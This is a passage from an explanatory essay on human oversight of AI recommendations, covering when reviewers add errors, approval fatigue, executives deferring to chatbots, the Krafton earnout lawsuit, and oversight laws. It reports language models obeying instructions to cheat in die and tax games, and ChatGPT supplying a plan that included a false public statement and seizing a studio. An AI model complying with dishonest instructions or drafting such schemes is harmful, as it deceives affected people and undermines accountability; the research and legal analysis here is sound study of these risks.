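*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

When 2% of recommendations are wrong, the right-hand side is 49, so the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. The reviewer in the example is only about 17 times as likely. If she still caught half of the errors, she could overturn at most ten of the 980 right recommendations without adding more errors than she removed. Put more simply, more than half of the recommendations she overturns must have been wrong. In the example, only about a quarter of them were.

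The same reviewer would be useful if the system were worse. If 200 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, she would correct 100 of them and spoil 24 correct ones, leaving 124 errors. She breaks even when the system is wrong about 5.7% of the time. If a company improves its software past that point without changing how it reviews the output, its reviewer will introduce more errors than she corrects.

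The formula holds only if overturning a wrong recommendation leads to the right decision. That is always so for a yes-or-no decision, but a manager who rejects a recommendation to close the wrong shop may pick another wrong shop. In that case, *c* should include only the errors she corrects.

Errors also often differ in cost, which a simple count ignores. Let *W* be the cost of letting a wrong recommendation through and *R* the cost of overturning a right one. Leaving aside the reviewer's salary, review is worthwhile if *ecW* > (1 − *e*)*fR*. In the example, *W* must be more than about three times *R*. Suppose the system recommends releasing 1,000 payments, of which 20 are fraudulent. Each fraudulent payment would cost £50,000, while holding up an honest one costs £200 in delays and apologies. The reviewer saves £500,000 by stopping ten frauds and loses about £6,000 by holding up honest payments,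 so the company should keep her even though she increases the number of errors.

Wrongly overruling a system can also do more harm than wrongly following it. If a system warns a food company about contaminated batches, dismissing a correct warning may be far worse than destroying good food. A reviewer there could reduce the total number of errors and still make the company's results worse. The share of errors caught can also mislead, because a reviewer who catches half of them may be catching the less serious ones.

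### People and machines against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are directly relevant to human-in-the-loop arrangements.

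They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If only task performance had mattered, it would have been better on average to use just the person or just the AI, whichever did better alone.

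The result depended on the task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination of person and machine did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19, though this gain wasn't statistically different from zero. Most of what companies ask reviewers to approve are choices from fixed options.

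Whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with mattered even more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own.

One set of experiments in the analysis shows the difference. The researchers used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on both fake hotel reviews and pictures of birds. People alone identified 55% of the hotel reviews correctly. With the AI they reached 69%, but they still made 31 errors per 100 reviews, compared with 27 for the AI alone. With the birds, people alone were 81% accurate and reached 90% with the AI, making ten errors per 100 pictures compared with the AI's 27.

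Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This hypothesis would explain both results. Companies commonly buy a system because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to correct it. If the hypothesis is right, those staff may be poor judges of when to trust the system.

These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and mostly tested AI that didn't generate text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35. Excluding outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

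The shortfall is based on only 54 experiments, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers describe their own checks of this work as small. They included only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of the systems tested are probably older than the ones companies use now. Testing newer systems may not strengthen the case for human review, though, because a system that gets better at a task while its reviewers stay the same is more likely to outperform them.

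A company's reviewer may know something the machine doesn't, an advantage the experiments leave out. In tasks like the hotel reviews and the bird pictures, the person and the machine look at the same text or image. But a regional manager may know about the roadworks outside a shop when the closure system doesn't. If she has time to think about the shop, she could catch errors that no amount of computing would have removed.

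A company can find out whether its reviewers catch the system's mistakes by recording what the system recommended before anyone changed it, and checking later whether the recommendation or the final decision was right. If it only compares staff who use the system with staff who don't, it will probably see an improvement and conclude that the arrangement works, without learning whether the approval step adds anything.

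### Losing the skill to supervise

Most experiments are short, but a company's reviewer may do the job for years. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the central one: the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most.

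Suppose a bank's credit analysts used to assess twenty applications a day, but software now decides the ordinary ones and passes on only the odd cases. After five years, the older analysts are out of practice, and the newer ones have never assessed an ordinary application. If the software then starts approving loans it should refuse, the bank will need people who can recognise a bad ordinary loan on sight, but it has stopped training them.

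Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and may edit files, search databases or make payments. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while supervising the agent. Its plans and records of actions are long and appear faster than she can read them, and she must repeatedly decide whether to let it continue. This can lead to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The agent also does the work that used to keep their skills sharp.

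They also describe how this could affect the agents' training. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. A tired reviewer approves confident summaries that are easy to skim. If developers count her approvals as successes, training will favour such summaries, making problems even harder for her to notice.

Some evidence suggests that human reviewers miss the machine's mistakes, but it isn't conclusive. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The programmers also became so distant from the code that they struggled to find and fix simple faults. Other users report that supervising agents is mind-numbing, and an early brain-recording study found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But the essay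 writers weren't supervising anything, and users' complaints don't measure how many errors they miss. Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper with no measurements of its own. Settling the question would require following the same reviewers for a year or more and regularly testing them on known errors.

To the objection that people will adapt to agents as people did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise before its plan is complete. This reply seems right for long tasks, but less so for a single payment with the invoice attached.

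Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, because users rarely study explanations in detail and explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. In the 2024 analysis of pooled experiments, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it came with an explanation, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may account for this.

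A company can't detect approval fatigue from how often its reviewers disagree with the system alone. If a reviewer rejected 5% of an agent's requests in January and 1% in June, the agent may have improved or she may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests to see whether she catches them. The company could then estimate *c* from the planted errors she catches and *f* from the sound requests she rejects.

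Some ways of organising review seem to help, though common-sense ones often fail. In a second experiment reported by Skitka, with 144 students, adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify the computer's instructions made no difference either, nor did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining automation bias to them beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors, in which students failed to notice that the computer should have given an instruction.

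Dividing the work between people and the system looks more promising than having people check all of the system's work. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when each handled different parts of a task, although this too is only a correlation. At the retailer, the system could compare sales and rents across three hundred shops, and the regional manager could report on roadworks, leases and local plans before she saw its recommendation. She would then supply facts the system lacks instead of guessing which of its scores was wrong.

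## Why do executives defer to a machine, and what changes when they do?

The pilots, recruiters and radiologists in those experiments got a machine's output whether they wanted it or not. Executives can usually choose whether to consult one. A chief executive deciding whether to buy a rival doesn't have to ask a chatbot, and she can ignore its answer. She *defers* to the system if she adopts its recommendation because the system made it, without judging the reasons for it.

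### Belief, effort and cover

Suppose a finance director has software that forecasts next year's sales, and she puts its figure into the budget unchanged. She may believe the software forecasts better than she does, or she may want to save herself three weeks of work. She may also want to be able to tell the board, if sales fall short, that the figure came from the software.

The budget looks the same whichever motive the director has, and she may well have more than one. Her motive matters if a colleague proves that the old method has been more accurate for three years running. If she deferred because she believed in the software, she will go back to the old method. If she was saving effort, she will go back only if somebody gives her the three weeks. If she wanted cover, she needs the board to think that using the software was respectable, whether or not it was accurate.

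Executives can sensibly defer to a machine when they believe its answer is right. In the pooled experiments, when the AI was better at a task than people, adding a person made the result worse on average. Company law also lets directors rely on advice, within limits. Saving effort is a large part of why companies buy software. Deferring to avoid blame is harder to defend because it doesn't improve the decision.

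This last motive is called *moral outsourcing*, a term the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined for placing responsibility for ethical decisions on something outside oneself, often an algorithm. She was describing people who build technology and then blame it for the harm it does, or say they were only doing their job. The term also fits people who get angry at machines for taking jobs and forget the companies that installed them. A finance director who trusts her software, or is just lazy, hasn't outsourced moral responsibility as long as she still answers for the budget.

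Wanting an excuse can't be the whole reason people defer to a machine. If it were, holding them accountable for the result should make them check more carefully, and in the experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers it made no significant difference to pilots. Executives may have more use for an excuse than a pilot in a simulator does, but the studies below also suggest that people seldom look for one, though they use one when it is available.

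### Forecasting a share price

In the best-known experiment on executives, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025, *Research*, Harvard Business Review) asked about 300 managers and executives to predict the share price of the chip-maker Nvidia a month ahead. According to Çelebi (2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*), each participant saw a chart of recent prices and made a private forecast. Half then discussed the share with colleagues while the other half put questions to ChatGPT, and everyone could then revise their forecast.

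Executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

A wish to save effort or avoid blame explains little of why the participants revised their forecasts. They had already made a forecast, so consulting ChatGPT was extra work, and they had no board to face if they were wrong. They most likely revised because they thought they had learned something. That isn't quite the same as deference, since someone who asked good questions and weighed the answers would also have revised.

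The result on accuracy is limited because every forecast was for Nvidia's share price. The experiment doesn't show whether ChatGPT would also have made forecasts for other companies worse, and if Nvidia's price had risen faster, the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate. The shift towards optimism is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the price did next.

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, suggest a possible source of the optimism. They gave language models past returns and price charts and asked for short-term forecasts. The returns of individual shares tend to reverse, but the models forecast that trends would continue. Their forecasts were too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. The study tested models, not executives, so it doesn't replicate the experiment. But the experiment's researchers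 had chosen Nvidia because its price had risen so much, and a model that extends trends would have forecast further gains.

If five directors each ask the same chatbot about an acquisition the night before a meeting, they may all arrive with the same slant and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. This is less likely when they ask different colleagues, who don't all make the same mistake.

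### Telling a machine to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports 13 experiments that provide evidence on whether machines give people cover for misconduct. In the first experiments, participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported each result, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on up to six cents. They could therefore earn more by falsely reporting higher numbers.

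In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to let a machine report for them. The researchers varied how people instructed the machine.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| A machine following rules | Wrote down which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
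| A machine trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest | about 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves, or be seen, as cheats. Someone who writes the rule "if the roll is 1, report 6" has spelled out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit has only stated a preference and left the machine to determine what to report. The researchers had not expected the fall from 95% to 75%, since people who write the rules themselves can hardly deny what they told the machine to do.

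Some of the fall in honesty may come from how the researchers counted it. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been counted as honest 14% of the time. Choosing at random among the three sets of examples would give 33%. But participants also cheated more under these two methods when the researchers looked at the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. Changing the labels on the dial didn't affect the main result. The ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

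In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate at all. About half did, regardless of how they had to instruct the machine, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would delegate if they could give vague instructions. If people had wanted a way to excuse dishonesty, that option should have led more of them to delegate. Those who delegated were about as dishonest as in the first study. In later experiments, 74% of those who had tried both delegating the task and doing it themselves said they would rather do it themselves in future.

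Cheating also depended more on how vague the instructions were than on the machine. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines for more of it. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, they asked machines to declare slightly less than humans, an average of 82.9% of the income compared with 85.0%. A sales director who tells her team to reach a target and not to bother her with details gets much the same protection without any software. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an older experiment in which people who chose a human agent to share out money tended to choose the one who would give least. The paper itself reports that delegating to artificial agents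 encouraged prosocial behavior in a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, so delegating to a machine doesn't always make people behave worse.

People were less likely than language models to obey a dishonest instruction. When told to cheat as much as possible, people obeyed about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Language models obeyed about 60% of the time in the tax game and 95% in the die game. The most effective way to stop them was to add an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of each user's instructions, which is hard to do for every task in a company. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so the rates for models may no longer hold. The results for rules, examples and dials don't have this problem, because they came from simple programs and measured what people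 asked for.

The participants were members of the American public playing for up to 60 cents, and an executive has much more to gain and to lose. But the dial resembles the way a company sets up pricing or sales software, by naming a target and leaving the method open. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental-pricing program, marketed as a way to raise prices, that engaged in unlawful price fixing. They also found that people who could choose an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and chose fully dishonest machines more readily than fully dishonest humans. A company that buys whichever pricing tool raised revenue most at other firms may also be choosing a dishonest agent, without knowing it.

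An experiment found that people accept a machine's advice selectively. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), people played a die game for money after reading advice, some of it written by GPT-2, an early language model. Advice that encouraged lying made them lie more, even when they knew a machine had written it, but advice that encouraged honesty had no effect. The researchers suggest that an AI adviser can serve as a scapegoat. But the participants weren't deferring to the adviser, since its advice changed their behavior only when it encouraged the more profitable choice.

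### How Krafton tried to avoid an earnout

A chief executive's use of ChatGPT became public in a lawsuit over a video game studio. Vice Chancellor Will (2026), a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, set out the facts in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* after a three-day trial. The court hears many disputes between American companies and their investors.

In October 2021 Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought Unknown Worlds, the studio that makes *Subnautica*. It paid $500 million upfront and promised an *earnout*, a later payment that depends on how the business does after the sale. Krafton would pay the sellers $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million. The earnout was capped at $250 million, which it would reach at about $150 million in revenue.

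A buyer that owes an earnout can save money by holding the business back, so the sellers negotiated protection. The founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and the studio's head, Ted Gill, would keep control of its operations, including when to release games, for as long as any one of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for causes such as fraud or intentional dishonesty.

By May 2025 the studio planned to release *Subnautica 2* in August as an "early access" game, an unfinished version that players pay for and comment on. Krafton's finance team forecast that the release would lead to an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. Another internal analysis put the studio's value to Krafton at about $93.5 million.

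Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the purchase and thought the company had overpaid. He worried that paying the earnout would make him look like a "pushover". He also told Cleveland that the payment could reduce the studio's book value, and that he would have to answer for this as the person in charge of the investment.

Kim began to consider ways out, including dismissing the three men. On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him in a message that dismissing them for cause would probably not release Krafton from paying the earnout if the studio reached its sales target. She added that dismissal could bring a lawsuit and damage Krafton's reputation.

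Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which answered that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He complained to Park that under this contract Krafton could "only be dragged around", and asked her to contact the legal department.

At ChatGPT's suggestion, he also set up an internal task force called Project X. Its job was to negotiate a deal on the earnout or, failing that, to take over the studio. Kim asked ChatGPT what to do if there was no deal, and sent the resulting plan to Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. According to Will, Krafton followed most of its recommendations over the next month:

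- The plan advised Krafton to present the dispute as a matter of quality and fans' trust. On 12 June, Krafton posted a message on the studio's own websites, without its knowledge, saying that it had asked the founders to return to lead the game. The message added, falsely, that they were considering the offer.
- It advised locking down the publishing rights on Steam, the main online shop for the studio's games. Krafton did so, and the studio could no longer release the game.
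- It advised preparing material for a legal defence. Krafton's lawyers wrote to the founders demanding that they go back to their old jobs, and staff collected evidence of Cleveland's work on films.

Gill agreed to negotiate, but the talks stalled. On 27 June Yoon wrote to Kim that a takeover might be easier, and Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July Krafton fired all three men, and the only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early.

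Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the earnout. The judge could still learn what that conversation contained because Kim had told Park about it, and she had the later plan because Kim had shared it with Yoon. Nobody outside Krafton knows everything Kim asked ChatGPT or how many answers he discarded.

### What the court decided

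Fortis Advisors, which represented the studio's former shareholders, sued for breach of contract. By the trial, Krafton had dropped the reason given in its dismissal letters and argued instead that the founders had secretly half-retired and that all three men had downloaded large amounts of company data.

The judge rejected both arguments. The contract required an intentional act of dishonesty, which she took to mean an aim to deceive. The founders had cut back their work, but Krafton had long known and accepted this. The downloads were wrong, but the men made them to protect the studio's work from the takeover, kept the files confidential and gave them back. Krafton had therefore broken the contract by dismissing them without cause and taking control of the studio.

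On 16 March 2026 she ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill with full control over the game's release and to restore the studio's access to Steam. She did not reinstate the founders, since Gill had been running the studio and his return was enough to restore the control the contract promised. She also extended the earnout period by 258 days, as long as Krafton had kept Gill out, and left damages for later.

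The judge described Kim's use of ChatGPT in detail, but she decided the case on the contract, which Krafton would still have broken if Kim had thought of every step himself. Gioino (2026), in *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million*, an article in Fortune, wrote that she had also noted that executives should exercise independent human judgment and not hand good-faith decisions to an AI, but the opinion contains no such remark. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean company following ChatGPT management advice forced to backtrack by court* made a similar point, but described it as implied in the United States.

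The judge used Kim's chats as evidence that Krafton's stated reasons were a pretext. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger of Mayer Brown point out in *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* that the opinion sets no new legal standard for using AI. Confidential legal advice from a lawyer would normally have stayed out of court, but Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* explains that Kim's conversations had no such protection because he hadn't obtained the advice through counsel. An executive who hopes a chatbot will protect her from blame may therefore end up with a written record of what she wanted and when. Köbis and colleagues also note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

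The two sides settled before the court reached the question of damages. *Subnautica 2* had gone on sale in early access on 14 May 2026 and sold about four million copies within weeks, which reportedly triggered the full earnout, according to The Express Tribune's *Subnautica 2 success triggers $250m earnout payment for Krafton amid legal dispute* (2026). Fortis filed to withdraw the suit on 30 June, and Krafton confirmed this on 1 July without disclosing the amount, as Inven Global's *KRAFTON Resolves Management Dispute with 'Subnautica' Developer Unknown Worlds* reports. Gill stepped down under the settlement. Hitmarker's *Krafton agrees to pay bonuses to all Subnautica 2 staff* says that the studio's current staff will receive significantly more than the original agreement provided.

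### Did the chief executive defer to the chatbot?

On the day of the ruling, CNA described the dismissals as part of a takeover plan "hatched by ChatGPT". This matches the popular reading of the case, that a chief executive asked ChatGPT what to do and followed its advice.

Kim may well have deferred to ChatGPT on questions of method. He set up a task force because ChatGPT suggested one, and Krafton carried out most of a detailed plan that no experienced adviser seems to have written. He also proposed that ChatGPT draft the message to the fans.

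But he wanted to avoid the earnout before he asked the chatbot, and he was already thinking about dismissals when Park warned him against them. Krafton lost in court over both the dismissals and the seizure of control. The summary of the plan that the judge quoted doesn't recommend dismissing anyone. The chatbot's clearest contribution was a method for seizing control.

Kim's reaction to ChatGPT's first answer is even stronger evidence that he wasn't deferring to the machine. The answer broadly agreed with Park's warning that the earnout would be hard to escape. If Kim had been deferring, he would have stopped there. Instead he complained about the contract and kept asking. He treated the chatbot as people treated GPT-2 in the die game, following the advice that suited him and ignoring the rest. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder reads the case similarly in *How a Chatbot Broke Up a Corporate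 Marriage*, saying that Kim followed a chatbot because his human advisers weren't telling him what he wanted to hear.

Kim seems mostly to have wanted ChatGPT's help with something he had already decided to do, which isn't deference. Saving effort is also a plausible motive, since ChatGPT gave him a plan within a working day or so that lawyers might have refused to write or taken weeks over. Belief in the machine's superior judgment doesn't explain his behavior. Neither does wanting something to blame later, since that would have been a reason to keep ChatGPT's advice, and he deleted some of it. The deletions also make these conclusions uncertain, and an early exchange in which ChatGPT talked him out of a compromise would change them.

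The record gives little reason to think a human adviser would have refused, although many of the human agents did in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues. Fortune describes Kim as bypassing his lawyers, but he had brought in the legal department by the end of May, and it later wrote the letter to the founders. Yoon circulated his own plan for dealing with the studio and later suggested going ahead with the takeover. Another Krafton employee, Thiago Oliveira, told a colleague that he was starting to think people were making up excuses not to pay. Park's warning was the clearest objection, but it didn't stop the project.

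Accountability may even have made things worse. Kim expected to have to explain why the studio was worth less than Krafton had paid for it, and avoiding the earnout would have left him less to explain. Accountability encourages people to take care before they make a decision, but it can also encourage them to hide the cost of one that has gone badly.

Requiring a person to approve a machine's recommendations would have changed nothing at Krafton, because people already approved and carried out every step. ChatGPT couldn't lock an account, post a message or dismiss anyone. The people involved had the time and knowledge to refuse, and one of them had explained the risk in writing. Gill's dismissal stood until a court reversed it eight and a half months later.

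## What do laws that require human oversight demand?

Krafton's executives probably didn't break any of the main laws on human oversight by following ChatGPT's plan. Those laws mostly protect individuals from automated decisions about them, such as a refused loan or a dismissal, and at Krafton people made every decision.

Some laws restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, so a company can usually avoid the restriction by involving a person. Other laws require suppliers to build certain systems so that people can oversee them, and require the companies that use these systems to appoint overseers. These duties apply even if a person approves each decision.

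| Law | What it restricts or requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions about people, taken solely by machine | 25 May 2018 |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | 5 February 2026 |
| California: privacy agency's rules | Significant decisions without human involvement | 1 January 2027 |
| California: SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal based solely or primarily on a system | 1 July 2027 |
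| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Human oversight of "high-risk" systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |

### When a score is already the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

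There are three exceptions. A company may let a machine decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender that relies on either of these exceptions therefore has no human in the loop when the software refuses a loan. An employee looks at the case only if the applicant complains.

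In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out one way of avoiding Article 22 in Case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

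If SCHUFA had been right, nobody would have taken an automated decision. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically but left the decision to the lender, which could say that an employee had made it. The lender couldn't have given the applicant an explanation either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. They relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

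The judges didn't set a threshold for "strongly". If a bank's staff follow a score in 98% of cases, they may have stopped thinking, or the score may be good and they may have checked it each time. A court would have to look at what the staff did with each file. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper that classifies how people take part in automated decisions, therefore treats the legal status of a score separately from the effect of the people around it.

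The ruling matters to employers as well as banks. If a company buys rankings of job applicants from a supplier and interviews only the top ten, the supplier's ranking may already be the decision to reject everyone else, even if a recruiter signs the rejection letters.

### What the human has to do

The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to give companies a reason to add a person who does very little. The UK and California have tried to define how much a person has to do.

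The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced it. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, but ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count.

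The Act also loosened the rule so that British companies may now fully automate most of their significant decisions, as long as they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. A stricter rule remains for decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. The test of meaningful involvement therefore mostly determines whether a company owes people these safeguards. A lender will break the law if it offers none of the safeguards because it wrongly believes that its hurried approver is meaningfully involved.

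California's privacy agency sets a more definite test in its rules on automated decision-making technology, which cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The rules apply when a business uses a system's output without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who understands a ranking and can override it, but never opens an application, does not count as involved because she has not analysed the other relevant information.

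A business with no such reviewer has to warn people before it uses the technology, explain its use on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. It can often avoid the opt-out by letting people appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. Businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

The agency's test is better than the British one because a company can check whether it complies. A manager can find out whether her recruiters open the applications, but whether their involvement is "meaningful" is open to dispute. The agency's test doesn't directly address whether reviewers have enough time, though a nine-second review would fail it because nobody can analyse a file that quickly.

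### Dismissal by software in California

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that sets different rules depending on how much an employer relies on an automated decision system (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026).

An employer may not rely solely on the system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies on it primarily, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the output, and must describe the employee's own data on request. None of these extra duties apply if the employer relies on the system to a lesser extent.

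National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives an example in which software reads time cards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer finds in the employee's file that he is on protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag as a reason to dismiss him.

In that example the reviewer looks beyond the time cards, but the law doesn't always require this. She may corroborate the output with the data that produced it *or* with other information, such as a supervisor's evaluation or an interview with a witness. If software flags a warehouse worker as slow because his scanner kept failing, a reviewer who checks the scanner's records will find the same low figure. She would learn that the scanner was failing only by talking to him or his supervisor.

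The boundary between the rules is also unclear because, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out, the law doesn't define "primarily relies". Employers will be tempted to describe every score as one factor among several. The legislature anticipated this in part by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps employees who know about the system. But the written notice goes only to those whose employer admits to primarily relying on it, so others may never find out that they have anything to challenge.

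The penalty is $500 per violation. The state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and they can also seek punitive damages in court. Employees have no separate right to sue under it. A collective agreement can waive the law if the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management in other ways.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier. It would have applied to hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, and covered independent contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using even the most innocuous tools. He also wanted to see first how well the privacy agency's rules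 worked. The narrower law leaves hiring to those rules and to discrimination law.

### The five abilities in Article 14

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes the second approach. It imposes duties on *providers*, who develop a system or have it developed and sell it under their own name, and on *deployers*, who use it in their work. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively during use. The overseers must have five abilities, where appropriate and proportionate.

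Suppose a provider sells the retailer software that ranks applicants for jobs in its shops.

1. **Understanding.** The overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results. If the software had few examples of people returning to work after raising children, she needs to know that. She also needs some way of noticing if it suddenly starts rejecting everyone from one town.
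2. **Staying alert to automation bias.** She must be able to remain aware of this tendency. The Act uses the psychologists' term for it and stresses systems that recommend decisions for people to take.
3. **Interpreting.** She must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 could mean that an applicant has a 62% chance of staying for a year, or that he did better than 62% of the others, and these might lead her to different choices.
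4. **Overriding.** She must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Software that deletes the applications below its cut-off before she sees them would make this impossible.
5. **Stopping.** She must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or a similar procedure. Halting a ranking program is easy, but somebody still has to deal with the four hundred applications waiting in it.

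Awareness of automation bias is a weak protection, since explaining the bias to students beforehand prevented only some of their errors in Skitka's experiment. A provider can more easily supply the means to override or stop a system, because it can build them into the software.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The overseer could be on the loop, watching the rankings go out and stepping in when something looks wrong. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that she isn't idle when she doesn't step in, because she certifies a result by deliberately letting it through, provided that she would have stopped a defective one. That condition is hard to meet when she has four hundred rankings to watch.

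The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

### What the company that uses the system must do

Under Article 26, the retailer, as the deployer, would have to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would have to ensure that any data it controls is relevant to the system's purpose and sufficiently representative. It would also have to monitor the system and keep its automatic records for at least six months. If the retailer had reason to think the system posed a serious enough risk, it would have to stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.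 It would have to tell applicants that it was using the system on them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

"Authority" and "support" are the most useful words in the article. A junior recruiter may fully understand the ranking and still be afraid to reject it, because her director bought the software to save money. On a plain reading, the retailer has then failed to give her authority, even if her job description grants it. But the Act leaves companies free to organise their own staff, and sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases per overseer.

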